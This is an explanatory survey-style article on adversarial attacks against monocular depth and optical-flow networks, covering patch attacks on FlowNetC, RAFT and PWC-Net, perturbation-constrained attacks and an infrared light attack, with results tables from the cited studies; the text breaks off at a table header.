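# Adversarial attacks on monocular depth and optical-flow estimation

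## How do networks estimate depth and motion, and how are they attacked?

Monocular depth estimation predicts the distance to the scene at every pixel of a single ordinary image. Optical flow estimation predicts how far, and in which direction, each pixel moves between two consecutive video frames. Neural networks now do both, for robots, self-driving cars, 3D reconstruction and video editing. An adversarial attack on such a network is a change to its input, optimized to make the output wrong. The change may be a faint pattern over the whole image or a conspicuous pattern confined to a small region. The second kind is called an adversarial patch, and an attacker can print it and place it in a scene.

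Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, which output a single label. About five years later, Ranjan, Janai and colleagues extended them to optical flow in *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019). A depth network outputs one number per pixel and a flow network outputs two, so an attack on either can succeed to varying degrees.

### Depth from a single image

A single photograph does not determine the distances in a scene. *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus, 2014), an early and influential use of deep networks for this task, points out that infinitely many scenes could have produced any given image. Most are physically implausible, but the plausible ones still differ in overall scale. For example, a furnished room and a dollhouse copy of it can give the same picture. The camera adds further ambiguity. The survey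 *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows that two cameras with different fields of view, at different distances, can take nearly the same image of a room. With two views of a scene, geometry gives the depth once the matching points are known. A monocular network has only one view, so it must rely on cues learned in training, such as perspective and the usual sizes of objects.

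Eigen and colleagues also measured how much of the error comes from scale alone. When they corrected only the average logarithmic depth of each prediction on indoor images, the error fell from 0.41 to 0.33 for an older system, Make3D, and from 0.28 to 0.22 for their own network. Roughly a fifth of the error in both cases came from predicting the whole room as too large or too small.

Researchers therefore distinguish metric depth, in meters, from relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown scale and sometimes an unknown shift. If D is a valid relative depth map, so is αD + β for any positive α and, where the model leaves the shift open, any β. A scale-invariant error stays the same when every predicted distance is doubled, so it would not detect an attack that made the whole scene appear twice as far away.

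A supervised depth model learns from measured distances. The loss compares the model's prediction with a sensor reading wherever one exists. The readings come from a depth camera indoors and usually from a laser scanner on the road. They can be sparse, and Liu and colleagues report that about 5% of pixels have a measured depth in KITTI, a standard driving dataset.

Self-supervised models learn depth without depth-sensor measurements. In *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2018), the network predicts a depth map for one image. The training program uses that depth and the camera's change of position to calculate where each pixel should appear in a neighboring view. It then reconstructs the first image from the colors at those locations and penalizes differences from the original, since wrong depths produce the wrong colors.

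The neighboring view can come from the second camera of a stereo pair, whose position is known, or from the previous or next frame of a video. With video, a second network must also estimate the camera's movement, and the scale remains unknown because multiplying all depths and the camera's travel by the same factor leaves every pixel's projected position unchanged. Video training also assumes a static scene. A car that keeps pace with the camera stays in the same place in the image, as an infinitely distant object would, and some models learned to predict holes of infinite depth where such cars were. Godard and colleagues reduce the problem by excluding pixels that do not change between frames from the loss. This failure involves no attacker, but it shows how a training method can leave a particular blind spot.

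Foundation depth models are trained on much larger and more varied data. According to Liu and colleagues, Depth Anything used 1.5 million labeled images and 62 million unlabeled ones, for which other models produced approximate depth. It outputs relative depth. To estimate depth in meters from an arbitrary photograph, a model must also account for the unknown camera. Metric3D first converts each image to match a standard camera, while DepthPro predicts the focal length.

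### Motion as matching

Estimating optical flow takes less guesswork than estimating depth from a single image, because the network can compare two frames. The classical assumption, which Ranjan and colleagues restate, is brightness constancy, meaning that a point at (x, y) in the first frame keeps its brightness and reappears at (x+u, y+v) in the second. The pair (u, v) is the flow at that pixel, and estimating it means finding the matching point in the second frame. The match is often ambiguous, for example on a blank wall or along a straight edge (the aperture problem), so a flow network also uses the area around each point.

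*FlowNet* (Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2015) trained convolutional networks to estimate optical flow directly. In one of them, FlowNetC, an encoder turns each frame separately into a coarser grid of feature vectors. A correlation layer, which has no trainable weights, then takes the dot product between each feature vector from frame one and the vectors in a limited neighborhood in frame two. A high value means a good match. More convolutions follow, each widening the receptive field (the region of the image that can influence one value). A decoder then expands the result to a flow field at a quarter of the input resolution, and interpolation enlarges it to full size. Training data with known flow was scarce, because KITTI then had only 194 training pairs and Sintel, made from an animated film, had 1,041. The team therefore rendered 22,872 image pairs of chairs flying over photographs,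 and networks trained on them still generalized to the other datasets.

PWC-Net, by Sun, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *PWC-Net*, works from coarse to fine. It builds a pyramid of features, each level half the resolution of the one below, and starts at the coarsest. At every level it

- shifts ("warps") the second frame's features back by the flow found so far, so that only the leftover motion remains
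- correlates them with the first frame's features over a range of 4 pixels
- estimates the flow from the resulting cost volume and passes it on to the next finer level.

A small search range is enough because a one-pixel shift at the top of a seven-level pyramid corresponds to a 64-pixel shift in the full image. But small, fast objects can vanish at the coarse levels, and errors made there are hard for later levels to correct.

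*RAFT* (Teed and Deng, 2020) replaced the cascade with a single flow field at one eighth of the image resolution. It correlates every feature vector of the first frame with every feature vector of the second and stores the results, so this step runs only once. The flow starts at zero everywhere. A small recurrent unit then repeatedly looks up the stored correlations around each pixel's current match and outputs a correction to the flow, using the same weights each time. Coarser copies of the stored correlations let it handle large displacements too. Teed and Deng ran more than 100 iterations without the estimate diverging.

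Many later methods keep RAFT's repeated refinement, according to *Learning Optical Flow with Task-Oriented Feature Adaptation* (2026). *WAFT* (Wang and Deng, 2025) shows that this refinement can work without a cost volume. Its method fetches only the one feature vector that the current flow points to and leaves long-range matching to a transformer. The best version has an average error of 0.30 pixels on the Spring benchmark, compared with 1.48 for RAFT and 2.29 for PWC-Net. That version uses the frozen encoder of Depth Anything V2, a depth model, so depth and flow estimation now share components. Much of the evidence on attacks predates this design.

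### Measuring the damage

The usual measure for flow is the end-point error (EPE), the length of the difference between the predicted and the true flow vector. If a pixel moves by (3, 4) and the network predicts (0, 0), the EPE is √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels. Papers normally report the average over the image, which doesn't show how the error is spread. An error of 100 pixels on 1% of the image and none elsewhere has the same average as an error of 1 pixel everywhere.

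Relative depth error is predicted depth minus true depth, divided by true depth. For a car 20 meters away, a prediction of 26 meters has a relative error of +0.3, and a prediction of 14 meters has an error of −0.3. Overestimating the distance is worse for a vehicle that has to brake, but benchmarks tend to average the absolute value, which discards the sign. Another common score is the share of pixels where prediction and truth differ by a factor of less than 1.25, a test both predictions for the car would fail.

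Papers differ on what they compare an attacked prediction with. Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, compare it with the network's own unattacked output. They want to separate robustness from accuracy, and they note that the true flow of an altered pair of frames is unknown. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) treats the true flow as unchanged, because an imperceptible perturbation moves nothing in the scene. The two comparisons can give different errors. If the true flow is (3, 4), the clean prediction is (3, 3) and the attacked prediction is (0, 0), the EPE is 5 pixels against the true flow and about 4.2 against the clean prediction. The difference can be large for a network that is inaccurate even without an attack.

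### The attack as an optimization problem

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss on given images. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker's problem is

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

where θ stands for the weights, x for the image (or pair of frames), y for the correct output, δ for the perturbation and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. A targeted attack instead picks a desired output, say zero motion everywhere, and minimizes the distance to it.

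The meaning of a result depends heavily on the set S of allowed changes. The most common choice caps the change to every color value (an L∞ bound). With colors on a scale from 0 to 1, a bound of 0.02 is 0.02 × 255 ≈ 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 115 to 125. An L2 bound limits the combined size of all the changes but permits a few large ones. A patch attack limits how many pixels can change but lets those pixels take any valid color. Comparing attacks across these choices is risky because the same bound, such as 0.02, allows different changes under different norms.

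To find a good δ, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells for each color value whether raising or lowering it increases the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value by the full allowance in the indicated direction, once. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the move in small steps:

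xₙ₊₁ = clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇L(xₙ)) )

Here α is the step size, one gray level in their experiments, and "clip" moves any value outside the bound, or outside the valid colors, to the nearest permitted one. This method is called the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM). Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure for a general set S, projecting back onto S after each step. Mądry and colleagues started it from random points inside the set. With 100,000 starts on each of several images, the final losses were close together, and they took this as evidence that PGD comes near the best a gradient-based attacker can do. Their networks classified small images, so the result is suggestive at most for depth and flow.

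An attack's strength depends partly on its step size and loss function. An earlier flow attack took N steps of size ε/N, where ε is the bound on the perturbation. This keeps the perturbation within the bound, but Schmalfuss and colleagues object that the attack stops just as it reaches the bound, when it should continue searching for the worst perturbation. For the loss, Ranjan and colleagues used the cosine of the angle between the clean and attacked flow. Minimizing it reverses the apparent motion, but the cosine ignores length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) count as identical even though they are 5 pixels apart. Endpoint error (EPE) accounts for length, but its gradient is undefined where the two flows are equal. An attack that starts from the unaltered frames and uses the clean prediction as its reference begins at that point. Starting from a random perturbation avoids this problem.

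None of these methods is guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in S. The error an attack achieves is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case error, and a failed attack is only weak evidence that a network is robust.

### Surviving the camera

A perturbation computed for one exact image may stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. Kurakin and colleagues computed perturbations with no allowance for the camera, printed the altered images, and photographed them with a phone held roughly straight on in normal indoor light. Many of the photographs still fooled the classifier, but such perturbations tend to fail over a wider range of viewpoints.

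*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation, which builds the variation into the optimization. The attacker specifies a range of positions, sizes, rotations, lighting conditions and camera noise. At each gradient step, the program randomly samples conditions from that range, simulates how the pattern would look under each, and follows the average gradient to optimize the expected loss. In physical tests with 100 photographs of each object, a classifier labeled a 3D-printed turtle a rifle, the attacker's target, in 82 photographs and recognized a turtle in 2. It gave a baseball its target label in only 59. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger, more visible perturbation.

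Ranjan and colleagues applied the same idea to optical flow, averaging over frame pairs, patch positions, rotations of up to 10 degrees and size changes of up to 5%. They used the network's output on clean frames as the reference, so they could use about 32,000 unlabeled driving frames instead of being limited to 200 annotated ones. The same approach applies to depth, with a different loss. In every case, the simulated range of conditions approximates the real one, and a pattern may fail under conditions the simulation left out.

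### What the attacker knows and controls

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning separately by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The terms white-box and black-box describe the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Someone attacking a commercial system is more likely to be a black-box attacker, who can't do this because they don't have the weights.

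*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) divides black-box attacks into interactive and non-interactive settings. In the interactive setting, the attacker can feed images to the network and observe the output; the paper cites a 2021 incident in which a hacker extracted the input and output stream of a Tesla's depth module. The attacker has no gradients but can still search by trial. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) does this with an evolution strategy, which tries many candidates and concentrates the search around the most damaging ones. In the non-interactive setting, the attacker has no access to the target network and must optimize the attack on a substitute, relying on it to transfer. White-box results overstate what this attacker can achieve, but they are the right ones to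 use for judging how badly a network can fail.

Attackers also differ in how much of the input they control. A digital attacker edits pixel values directly, and so needs access to the image stream. For optical flow, it also matters whether the attacker can edit both frames. Schmalfuss and colleagues perturb both, while *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* perturbs only the first. A physical attacker controls only part of what the camera sees, and the problem changes with where a patch is placed. A patch on the windshield stays still relative to the camera, so its true flow is zero, whereas the same patch on a road sign moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. All these attacks target a network that is already trained, whereas *BadDepth* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) poisons the training data to plant a hidden trigger.

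## Why can a small patch spoil motion estimates far outside the patch?

A patch that covers about 0.5% of a frame can spoil the estimated motion in about half of it. Ranjan and colleagues showed this in 2019 on FlowNetC, an early flow network with a correlation layer. They pasted the patch at the same spot in both frames, so the true motion there was zero, and did not change the rest of either frame.

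To make the patch, they searched for the pattern p that minimizes

E [ (f · f̃) / (‖f‖ ‖f̃‖) ]

Here f is the predicted flow for the clean frames, f̃ is the prediction with the patch p added, and E is the average over the sampled frames and patch placements. Minimizing this cosine pushes the predicted flow to reverse everywhere in the image, including far from the patch.

Ranjan and colleagues ran white-box attacks with a separate patch for each network, placing the patches at random positions in the KITTI 2015 driving images. A patch 102 pixels wide, covering 2.1% of the image, raised FlowNetC's average end-point error from 14.56 to 82.41 pixels. Even a patch 25 pixels wide (0.1% of the image) doubled FlowNetC's error. With the 102-pixel patch, the error of FlowNet2, a stack of several FlowNet-type networks, rose from 11.90 to 38.57. The errors of the coarse-to-fine networks barely changed.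 PWC-Net's rose from 11.03 to 11.86, and that of SpyNet, an earlier network of the same kind, rose from 20.26 to 21.22.

They also optimized one universal patch on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and tested it on other methods. The patch moved as if it were attached to a static object such as a traffic sign. FlowNetC's error rose to 86.12 pixels. It was still 80.69 when the patch area was excluded from the average, so almost all the damage was outside the patch. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because FlowNet2 contains a FlowNetC. PWC-Net's error stayed at about 11 pixels even though the optimization had targeted it. The errors of two classical methods, LDOF and EpicFlow, changed by at most 3%.

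Ranjan and colleagues printed the universal patch, placed it in a real scene and filmed it. FlowNetC's estimates got worse whether or not the camera moved, while the attack on FlowNet2 worked better with a moving camera. The effect vanished when a person stepped in front of the patch. The team demonstrated this on video but did not measure the errors. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems said in *Color patch could throw self-driving vehicles off track* (2019) that creating the pattern takes three to four hours. It called the risk to cars on the road extremely low, though the team had warned major manufacturers some months earlier. Manufacturers keep their designs secret, so the researchers could only guess whether any car used optical flow.

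### The encoder-decoder explanation

FlowNetC and FlowNet2 are encoder-decoder networks, whereas the networks that resisted the patch use a coarse-to-fine pyramid. Ranjan and colleagues concluded that the encoder-decoder design caused the vulnerability, and they examined the networks' internals to find out why.

The Zero-Flow test in "Attacking Optical Flow" pastes a universal patch onto an image of random noise and gives the network the same image twice. Nothing moves between the two frames, so the correct output is zero everywhere. In FlowNetC's encoder, the influence of the patch spread from layer to layer until it covered the whole image. The decoder's upsampling layers reduced the spread but strongly amplified the signal. The layers that output the flow combine signals from the encoder and decoder, and the result was a large error across the image. PWC-Net also predicted large motions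 at its coarse levels, with or without the patch, but its finer levels mostly corrected them.

This is a plausible account of how a disturbance travels through FlowNetC, but it doesn't establish where the disturbance starts. The five networks in the study also differ in many ways besides their overall layout.

### Too many matches

An encoder-decoder design is not enough to make an optical-flow network vulnerable to patches. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (Schrodi, Saikia and Brox, 2021) tested FlowNetS, an encoder-decoder network with no pyramid and no correlation layer. An optimized patch 102 pixels wide, placed at the most damaging position in each image, raised its error from 14.33 to 17.35 pixels. The same kind of attack raised the error of FlowNetC, a sibling network that has a correlation layer, from 11.50 to 52.66 pixels. This difference suggests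 that the correlation layer may be the source of the vulnerability.

To test this, they swapped features inside FlowNetC:

- They pasted a patch of random noise into the frames, ran the network and saved its intermediate results.
- They put an adversarial patch of the same size at the same position and ran the network again.
- During that second run, they replaced the output of one component with the saved version and measured the error.

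Random noise is a good control because it hides the same part of the scene as the adversarial patch. Without any replacement, the adversarial patch gave an error of 25.95 pixels. Replacing the output of the correlation layer reduced the error to 12.67, close to the 11.50 for clean images. Replacing the features that enter the correlation layer reduced it to 11.31, as expected, since clean inputs give clean correlations. FlowNetC also has a convolution that carries features past the correlation layer, and replacing its output did not reduce the error (28.36). Nearly all of the harm therefore passes through the correlation layer.

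The optimized patches contain repeating, self-similar patterns, and Schrodi and colleagues trace the attack to the classical aperture problem. Suppose a pattern of vertical stripes repeats every 8 pixels. It looks the same after a sideways shift of 8 or 16 pixels, or after any shift up or down. Someone who sees only stripes through an opening can't tell these motions apart, but could if the pattern's edge were visible.

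In a flow network, the receptive field before the correlation layer acts as the opening. FlowNetC's is 31 × 31 pixels, which fits easily inside a patch 102 pixels wide. Inside the patch, the correlation layer compares stripes with stripes, so it gives many displacements a high score. Later layers spread these false matches into the surrounding area, where they outnumber the true ones. The receptive field is 106 × 106 pixels in RAFT and 631 × 631 at PWC-Net's first correlation layer, large enough to include some of the scene around the patch. RAFT's all-pairs correlations extend its coverage further.

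The two explanations are largely compatible. Schrodi and colleagues accept that the decoder can amplify the effect, and the Zero-Flow test shows how a local disturbance could reach the rest of the image. FlowNetS can spread an error in the same way but lacks the ambiguous correlations that trigger it.

### Stripes, a sturdier FlowNetC and a weaker RAFT

If ambiguous matches are the cause, a repetitive pattern should work without optimization. Schrodi and colleagues drew a disc of fine black and white vertical stripes and moved it over a grid of positions in each image. With a disc 102 pixels wide, FlowNetC's error rose from 11.50 to 23.41 pixels at the median position and to 46.12 at the worst, close to the 52.66 of the optimized patch. Lower contrast or wider stripes made the disc less harmful.

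The effect of disc size also fits this explanation. At the median position, a disc 25 pixels wide left FlowNetC's error almost unchanged at 11.66. That disc is smaller than the 31-pixel receptive field, so the field always includes some of the scene. A disc 51 pixels wide raised the error to 15.81.

The 102-pixel disc had little effect at the median position on the other networks except FlowNet2. RAFT's error even fell slightly, from 5.86 to 5.49 pixels, probably because the disc replaced some difficult pixels with easy ones. Schrodi and colleagues counted the true flow under the motionless disc as zero, and RAFT predicts zero there. At the worst position, the disc still harmed every network, raising RAFT's error to 8.69 and FlowNet2's from 10.07 to 21.63. The optimized patch had raised FlowNet2's error only to 12.40, so the optimization had missed stronger patterns. Low errors under an optimized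 patch are therefore limited evidence of robustness.

Schrodi and colleagues then redesigned FlowNetC as Robust FlowNetC, which has more and smaller convolutions before the correlation layer. These widen the receptive field from 31 to 103 pixels. The network's error is 9.95 pixels on clean images and rises to 13.08 with the striped disc and 12.16 with an optimized patch, each at its worst position. The network also estimated the motion correctly when the patch moved between frames, even against the motion of its surroundings, although it misjudged rotations.

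They had also switched to RAFT's training procedure, so this comparison alone can't show that the receptive field made the difference. A series of encoders with receptive fields from 19 to 103 pixels provides better evidence. Worst-case error generally fell as the receptive field grew, apart from two small peaks for the versions with larger filters.

Dilation also widens the receptive field, by spacing out the pixels that each filter takes as input. The most dilated version was much less accurate on clean images, with an error of 18.81 pixels. An optimized patch at the worst position raised this to 23.40, but a patch of random noise raised it to 23.32. In that network, the adversarial pattern added almost no error beyond that caused by covering part of the scene. Covering part of the scene may also cause some of the remaining worst-case error in other robust networks.

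The reverse experiment made RAFT more vulnerable. Schrodi and colleagues gave it FlowNetC's encoder and removed its context encoder, a separate part that processes the first frame and helps guide the refinement. They retrained the network after each change. The errors below are for the 102-pixel-wide striped disc at the worst position.

| Version of RAFT | Clean error | Error with the disc |
|---|---|---|
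| Original | 5.86 | 8.69 |
| Without the context encoder | 6.88 | 10.09 |
| With FlowNetC's encoder | 5.84 | 10.50 |
| Both changes | 6.33 | 19.12 |

With both changes, the network is almost as accurate as before on clean images, but the disc triples its error, and repeated refinement does not correct this. Either change alone has only a modest effect, so a small receptive field before the correlation layer seems to make the network vulnerable mainly when it has no other good source of information about the scene. Even then, the error at the median position is only 7.03 pixels, well below FlowNetC's.

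All this concerns patches. Against Robust FlowNetC and the other networks, Schrodi and colleagues still succeeded with faint changes spread over the whole image.

### An error in the first study

Networks usually rescale colors before processing them, and the rescaling must match the one used in training. FlowNetC and FlowNet2 were trained on colors scaled from 0 to 1 with the average color subtracted. Schrodi and colleagues found that the 2019 study had instead scaled colors from −1 to 1 for these two networks, so the inputs were unlike the training data even without a patch.

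They repeated the attack with both versions. Without a patch, FlowNetC's error fell from 14.52 to 11.50 pixels after the correction. With a 102-pixel patch at the worst position, it fell from 94.51 to 52.66, and with a 153-pixel patch, from 197.00 to 51.99. FlowNetC remains highly vulnerable, so the main finding of Ranjan and colleagues still holds, but the effect is smaller.

The 102-pixel patch raised FlowNet2's error by 133% with the wrong scaling, from 11.82 to 27.59, but by 23% with the right scaling, from 10.07 to 12.40. The original case against encoder-decoder networks rested on FlowNetC and FlowNet2. Correcting the scaling removes much of the evidence from FlowNet2, though the striped disc shows that the network still has a weakness. The filmed demonstration used the same two networks, so it may also overstate the effect.

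### Do newer networks resist?

Other groups have repeated the attack. In *Spatially Constrained Adversarial Attack Detection and Localization in the Representation Space* (2023), Kim, Cintas and colleagues used patches 153 pixels wide on KITTI and on Sintel, a dataset from an animated film. On Sintel, FlowNetC's error rose from 3.18 to 42.45 pixels, while RAFT's rose from 1.66 to 2.85, an increase of about 70% from a low starting point. The large gap between the two networks therefore also appears outside driving scenes.

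Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Defenses*, tested a wider range of networks while studying filters that remove patches. They measured the spread directly, as the average change a 100-pixel patch causes in a network's own prediction outside the patch. The change was 73.74 pixels for FlowNetC, 1.78 for Robust FlowNetC and 0.33 for RAFT. Two later networks, GMA and the transformer-based FlowFormer, had changes of 0.56 and 0.57. RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer identified the patch as a motionless object and kept the flow around it intact.

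| Network | Ranjan and colleagues: optimized patch, random position | Schrodi and colleagues: optimized patch, worst position | Schrodi and colleagues: striped disc, worst position | Scheurer and colleagues: change outside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.56 → 82.41 | 11.50 → 52.66 | 11.50 → 46.12 | 73.74 |
| Robust FlowNetC | – | 9.95 → 12.16 | 9.95 → 13.08 | 1.78 |
| FlowNetS | – | 14.33 → 17.35 | 14.33 → 20.10 | – |
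| FlowNet2 | 11.90 → 38.57 | 10.07 → 12.40 | 10.07 → 21.63 | – |
| SpyNet | 20.26 → 21.22 | 24.26 → 27.47 | 24.26 → 27.46 | 1.48 |
| PWC-Net | 11.03 → 11.86 | 12.55 → 18.08 | 12.55 → 16.87 | 2.17 |
| RAFT | – | 5.86 → 8.48 | 5.86 → 8.69 | 0.33 |

All figures are in pixels, for KITTI 2015 images and patches 100 to 102 pixels wide. Figures in different columns are not directly comparable. Schrodi and colleagues picked the most damaging patch position in every image, which an attacker with a printed patch could hardly do. In the test by Scheurer and colleagues, RAFT had a clean error of only 0.63 pixels, probably because it had already trained on the KITTI images. That may have made it look more robust than it would be on an unfamiliar road.

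A hand-made checkerboard tested by Scheurer and colleagues fits less neatly with the self-similarity explanation. They designed it to trigger the filters, not to mislead the networks, and although it is repetitive, it changed FlowNetC's flow by only 1.19 pixels outside the patch. Repetition alone is evidently not enough. The pattern's spacing and direction also matter, as Schrodi and colleagues had already found for their stripes, which did the most harm when vertical or horizontal.

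A patch can be partly transparent rather than an opaque, colorful disc. In the white-box attack in *Hidden Patch Attacks for Optical Flow* (2021), Wortman varied the patch's transparency during optimization so that the pattern would work on any background. An attacker could then use transparent film to put the same pattern on many objects. Kim and colleagues note that researchers have also used a single patch to attack both a depth network and a flow network.

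### Breaking brightness constancy with infrared light

A striped patch gives a flow network too many good matches. An attacker can also spoil the correct match with a light that changes between frames, violating brightness constancy.

*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses infrared lights on a moving object. People can't see the light, but cameras built for use in the dark often lack a filter that would block it. The lights are meant to hide that object's movement, so the attack is more local than a patch that disrupts half the frame.

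The lights have to change between frames, which are about 33 milliseconds apart at 30 frames per second. Searching for the best pattern takes longer than that, so the attack has two stages. First, the object stops at each position while a genetic algorithm tries brightness settings on the real lights and keeps those that disturb the estimated flow most. This search requires the flow network's output but not its gradients. A small neural network then learns to produce each setting from the previous one, fast enough for a moving object. The search objective rewards a blank flow field and large brightness changes between frames. Of its three terms, the one for brightness changes contributed most to the attack on both networks.

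You et al. found that the attack works on RAFT and PWC-Net, two networks that resist patches well. Their main score approaches 1 as the estimated flow becomes blank. With RAFT at 10 refinement steps, the attack raised the score from 0.828 to 0.919. More refinement helped RAFT on the unaltered object, lowering the score from 0.900 at 5 steps to 0.814 at 15. Under attack, the score fell only from 0.935 to 0.912, so the extra steps recovered little of the lost motion.

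The attack worked best in moderate light. In bright light the infrared lights contributed too little to the object's appearance, and in dim light the networks estimated the motion poorly even without an attack. Distance made little difference between 30 and 120 centimeters. As the object's speed rose from 6 to 33 centimeters per second, the score for RAFT fell from 0.929 to 0.838. You et al. take this to mean that the attack is more effective on slow objects. However, they don't report scores without the attack at each speed, and faster objects produce more flow, so part of the drop may not be due to the attack.

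The scores are also hard to interpret. A score of 0.828 without any attack means that most of the frame was already blank, and the study doesn't report end-point errors, which would allow a comparison with patches. The second score is one minus the local variation of the flow, so a smooth or blank field scores high, but You and colleagues read a high value as a sign of chaotic flow. They also didn't compare their attack with lights that simply blink, so it is unclear how much the elaborate search adds.

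The target was a plastic plate with nine lights, moving along a track inside a dark box at up to about 1.2 kilometers per hour. The experiment shows that changing light can suppress the estimated motion of a nearby, slow object. You et al. did not test a full-sized vehicle, a moving camera or real daylight. An infrared filter on the camera would probably block most of the attack.

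## How far can an almost invisible perturbation change a motion field?

A large receptive field helps a network resist a patch because it takes in some of the unaltered scene, but a faint perturbation over the whole image leaves nothing unaltered. Schrodi and colleagues tested such perturbations on PWC-Net, RAFT and Robust FlowNetC, which all resist patches well, and could push the output towards almost any motion field they chose.

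Their targeted attack uses I-FGSM on both frames, with steps of 0.002 and a limit of 0.02 (five gray levels in an 8-bit image) on the change to any color value. One target was the true flow of a different street scene. Another was a field in the shape of the number 42, which took 100 steps. On ten randomly chosen KITTI frame pairs, they also tried tighter limits, down to 0.002 (half a gray level). The flow moved towards the target at every limit, and further at the looser ones.

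An attack can also target only certain objects. *Consistent Semantic Attacks on Optical Flow* (2022) describes attacks that corrupt the estimated motion of vehicles or people and leave the rest of the field almost unchanged, which makes the attack harder to detect.

Schrodi and colleagues made each targeted perturbation for a single pair of frames. They also searched for universal perturbations, with limits from 0.02 to 0.5. At the small limits the error hardly rose, except in some scenes with dark, uniform areas such as shadows or with fast camera motion. It rose sharply only at large limits, where the pattern is easy to see (a limit of 0.2 allows changes of up to 51 gray levels). Unprotected image classifiers, by contrast, are vulnerable to imperceptible universal perturbations. Schrodi and colleagues conclude that a faint attack on flow has to exploit the content of the specific frames.

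### The Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack

Schmalfuss and colleagues wanted an attack strong enough to measure how badly a network can fail, whether or not anyone could carry it out on a road. Their Perturbation-Constrained Flow Attack (PCFA) solves this problem:

minimize L(f̌, fᵗ) over δ₁ and δ₂

subject to ‖(δ₁, δ₂)‖₂ ≤ ε √(2IC)

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the perturbations of the two frames, f̌ is the flow predicted for the perturbed frames, fᵗ is the target flow, and L measures the distance between f̌ and fᵗ. I is the number of pixels in a frame and C is the number of color channels. The perturbed colors must also stay valid.

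The square root makes ε independent of the image size. A pair of color frames of 384 by 1280 pixels has 2 × 491,520 × 3 = 2,949,120 color values, and the square root of that is about 1,717. A bound of ε = 0.01 therefore allows an L2 norm of about 17.2. If the attack spreads the change evenly, every value moves by 0.01, or about 2.6 gray levels. But the bound limits only the sum of the squared changes, here to about 295, so the attacker could instead turn 98 pixels from black to white and leave the rest unchanged. Most of the experiments use ε = 0.005, which corresponds to an even change of 1.3 gray levels.

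Standard optimizers work best without constraints, so PCFA removes both of them. For the colors, it writes the perturbed frame as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimizes w. Any value of w gives a color between 0 and 1. For the size of the perturbation, it adds a penalty to the objective:

L(f̌, fᵗ) + μ · max(0, ‖(δ₁, δ₂)‖₂² − B²)

B is the bound, 17.2 in the example. The penalty is zero inside the bound and grows so steeply outside it that exceeding the bound isn't worthwhile. With ε = 0.01, Schmalfuss and colleagues set μ to 100,000, so exceeding the squared bound by only 0.01 adds 1,000 to the objective, whereas the flow error that the attack minimizes is typically a few tens of pixels.

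The penalty has a kink at the bound, which can make optimization harder. A smooth penalty would avoid the kink but require solving a series of optimization problems. In practice, L-BFGS worked well despite the kink. Unlike I-FGSM, it estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients and uses it to choose the direction and length of the next step.

PCFA came closer to its target than I-FGSM on all five networks and at every perturbation size in the comparison. It also used more computation, with 200 backward passes per frame pair (20 steps of 10 passes each) compared with 10 to 25 for I-FGSM. Part of its advantage may come from the longer search.

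### Choosing the target

In principle, any flow field can be the target. The two main choices were zero flow, which makes a moving scene appear still, and the reverse of the network's original prediction. Zero flow is the same for every image, so it also suits universal perturbations.

On the KITTI test images, RAFT's flow vectors average 32.37 pixels in length before the attack. With a zero target and ε = 0.005, a change of about one gray level, PCFA reduced this average to 3.54 pixels, erasing roughly nine tenths of the predicted motion. With ε = 0.05 the motion disappeared almost completely, though a change of 13 gray levels is probably visible as grain. At ε = 0.1 the attack could also bring the prediction close to the reversed flow and to a flow field taken from Sintel.

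These figures use the average end-point error as the loss L. This loss worked better than the squared error and the cosine that earlier flow attacks had used. With a zero target, the cosine loss left the perturbation at its starting value and RAFT's output unchanged, because a zero vector has no direction.

When the target was the reversed flow, the end-point error loss again came closest to it, moving RAFT's prediction 47.99 pixels from the unattacked one. In one configuration, the cosine loss moved the prediction 81.35 pixels but left it 129.44 pixels from the target. That configuration failed as a targeted attack, although it disrupted the output more than any other version.

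### One pattern for many frames

PCFA normally computes a separate perturbation for each frame. A joint perturbation is the same for both frames of a pair, and a universal one has to work on many pairs. Schmalfuss and colleagues optimized universal perturbations, both separate and joint, on small batches of frames.

For single image pairs, separate perturbations usually worked better than joint ones, but for universal perturbations the joint version was slightly better on all five networks. The optimizer must have missed stronger separate patterns, because an attacker who can choose two patterns can also choose two identical ones. Schmalfuss and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the individual batches.

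The table gives results in pixels for ε = 0.005. The first two columns of numbers show the average flow length that remains after an attack with a zero-flow target. The last two show how far a universal perturbation, optimized on separate training images, moved the network's prediction.

| Network | Flow left, perturbation made for the pair (KITTI) | Flow left, universal perturbation (KITTI) | Change from a universal perturbation (KITTI) | Change from a universal perturbation (Sintel) |
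|---|---|---|---|---|
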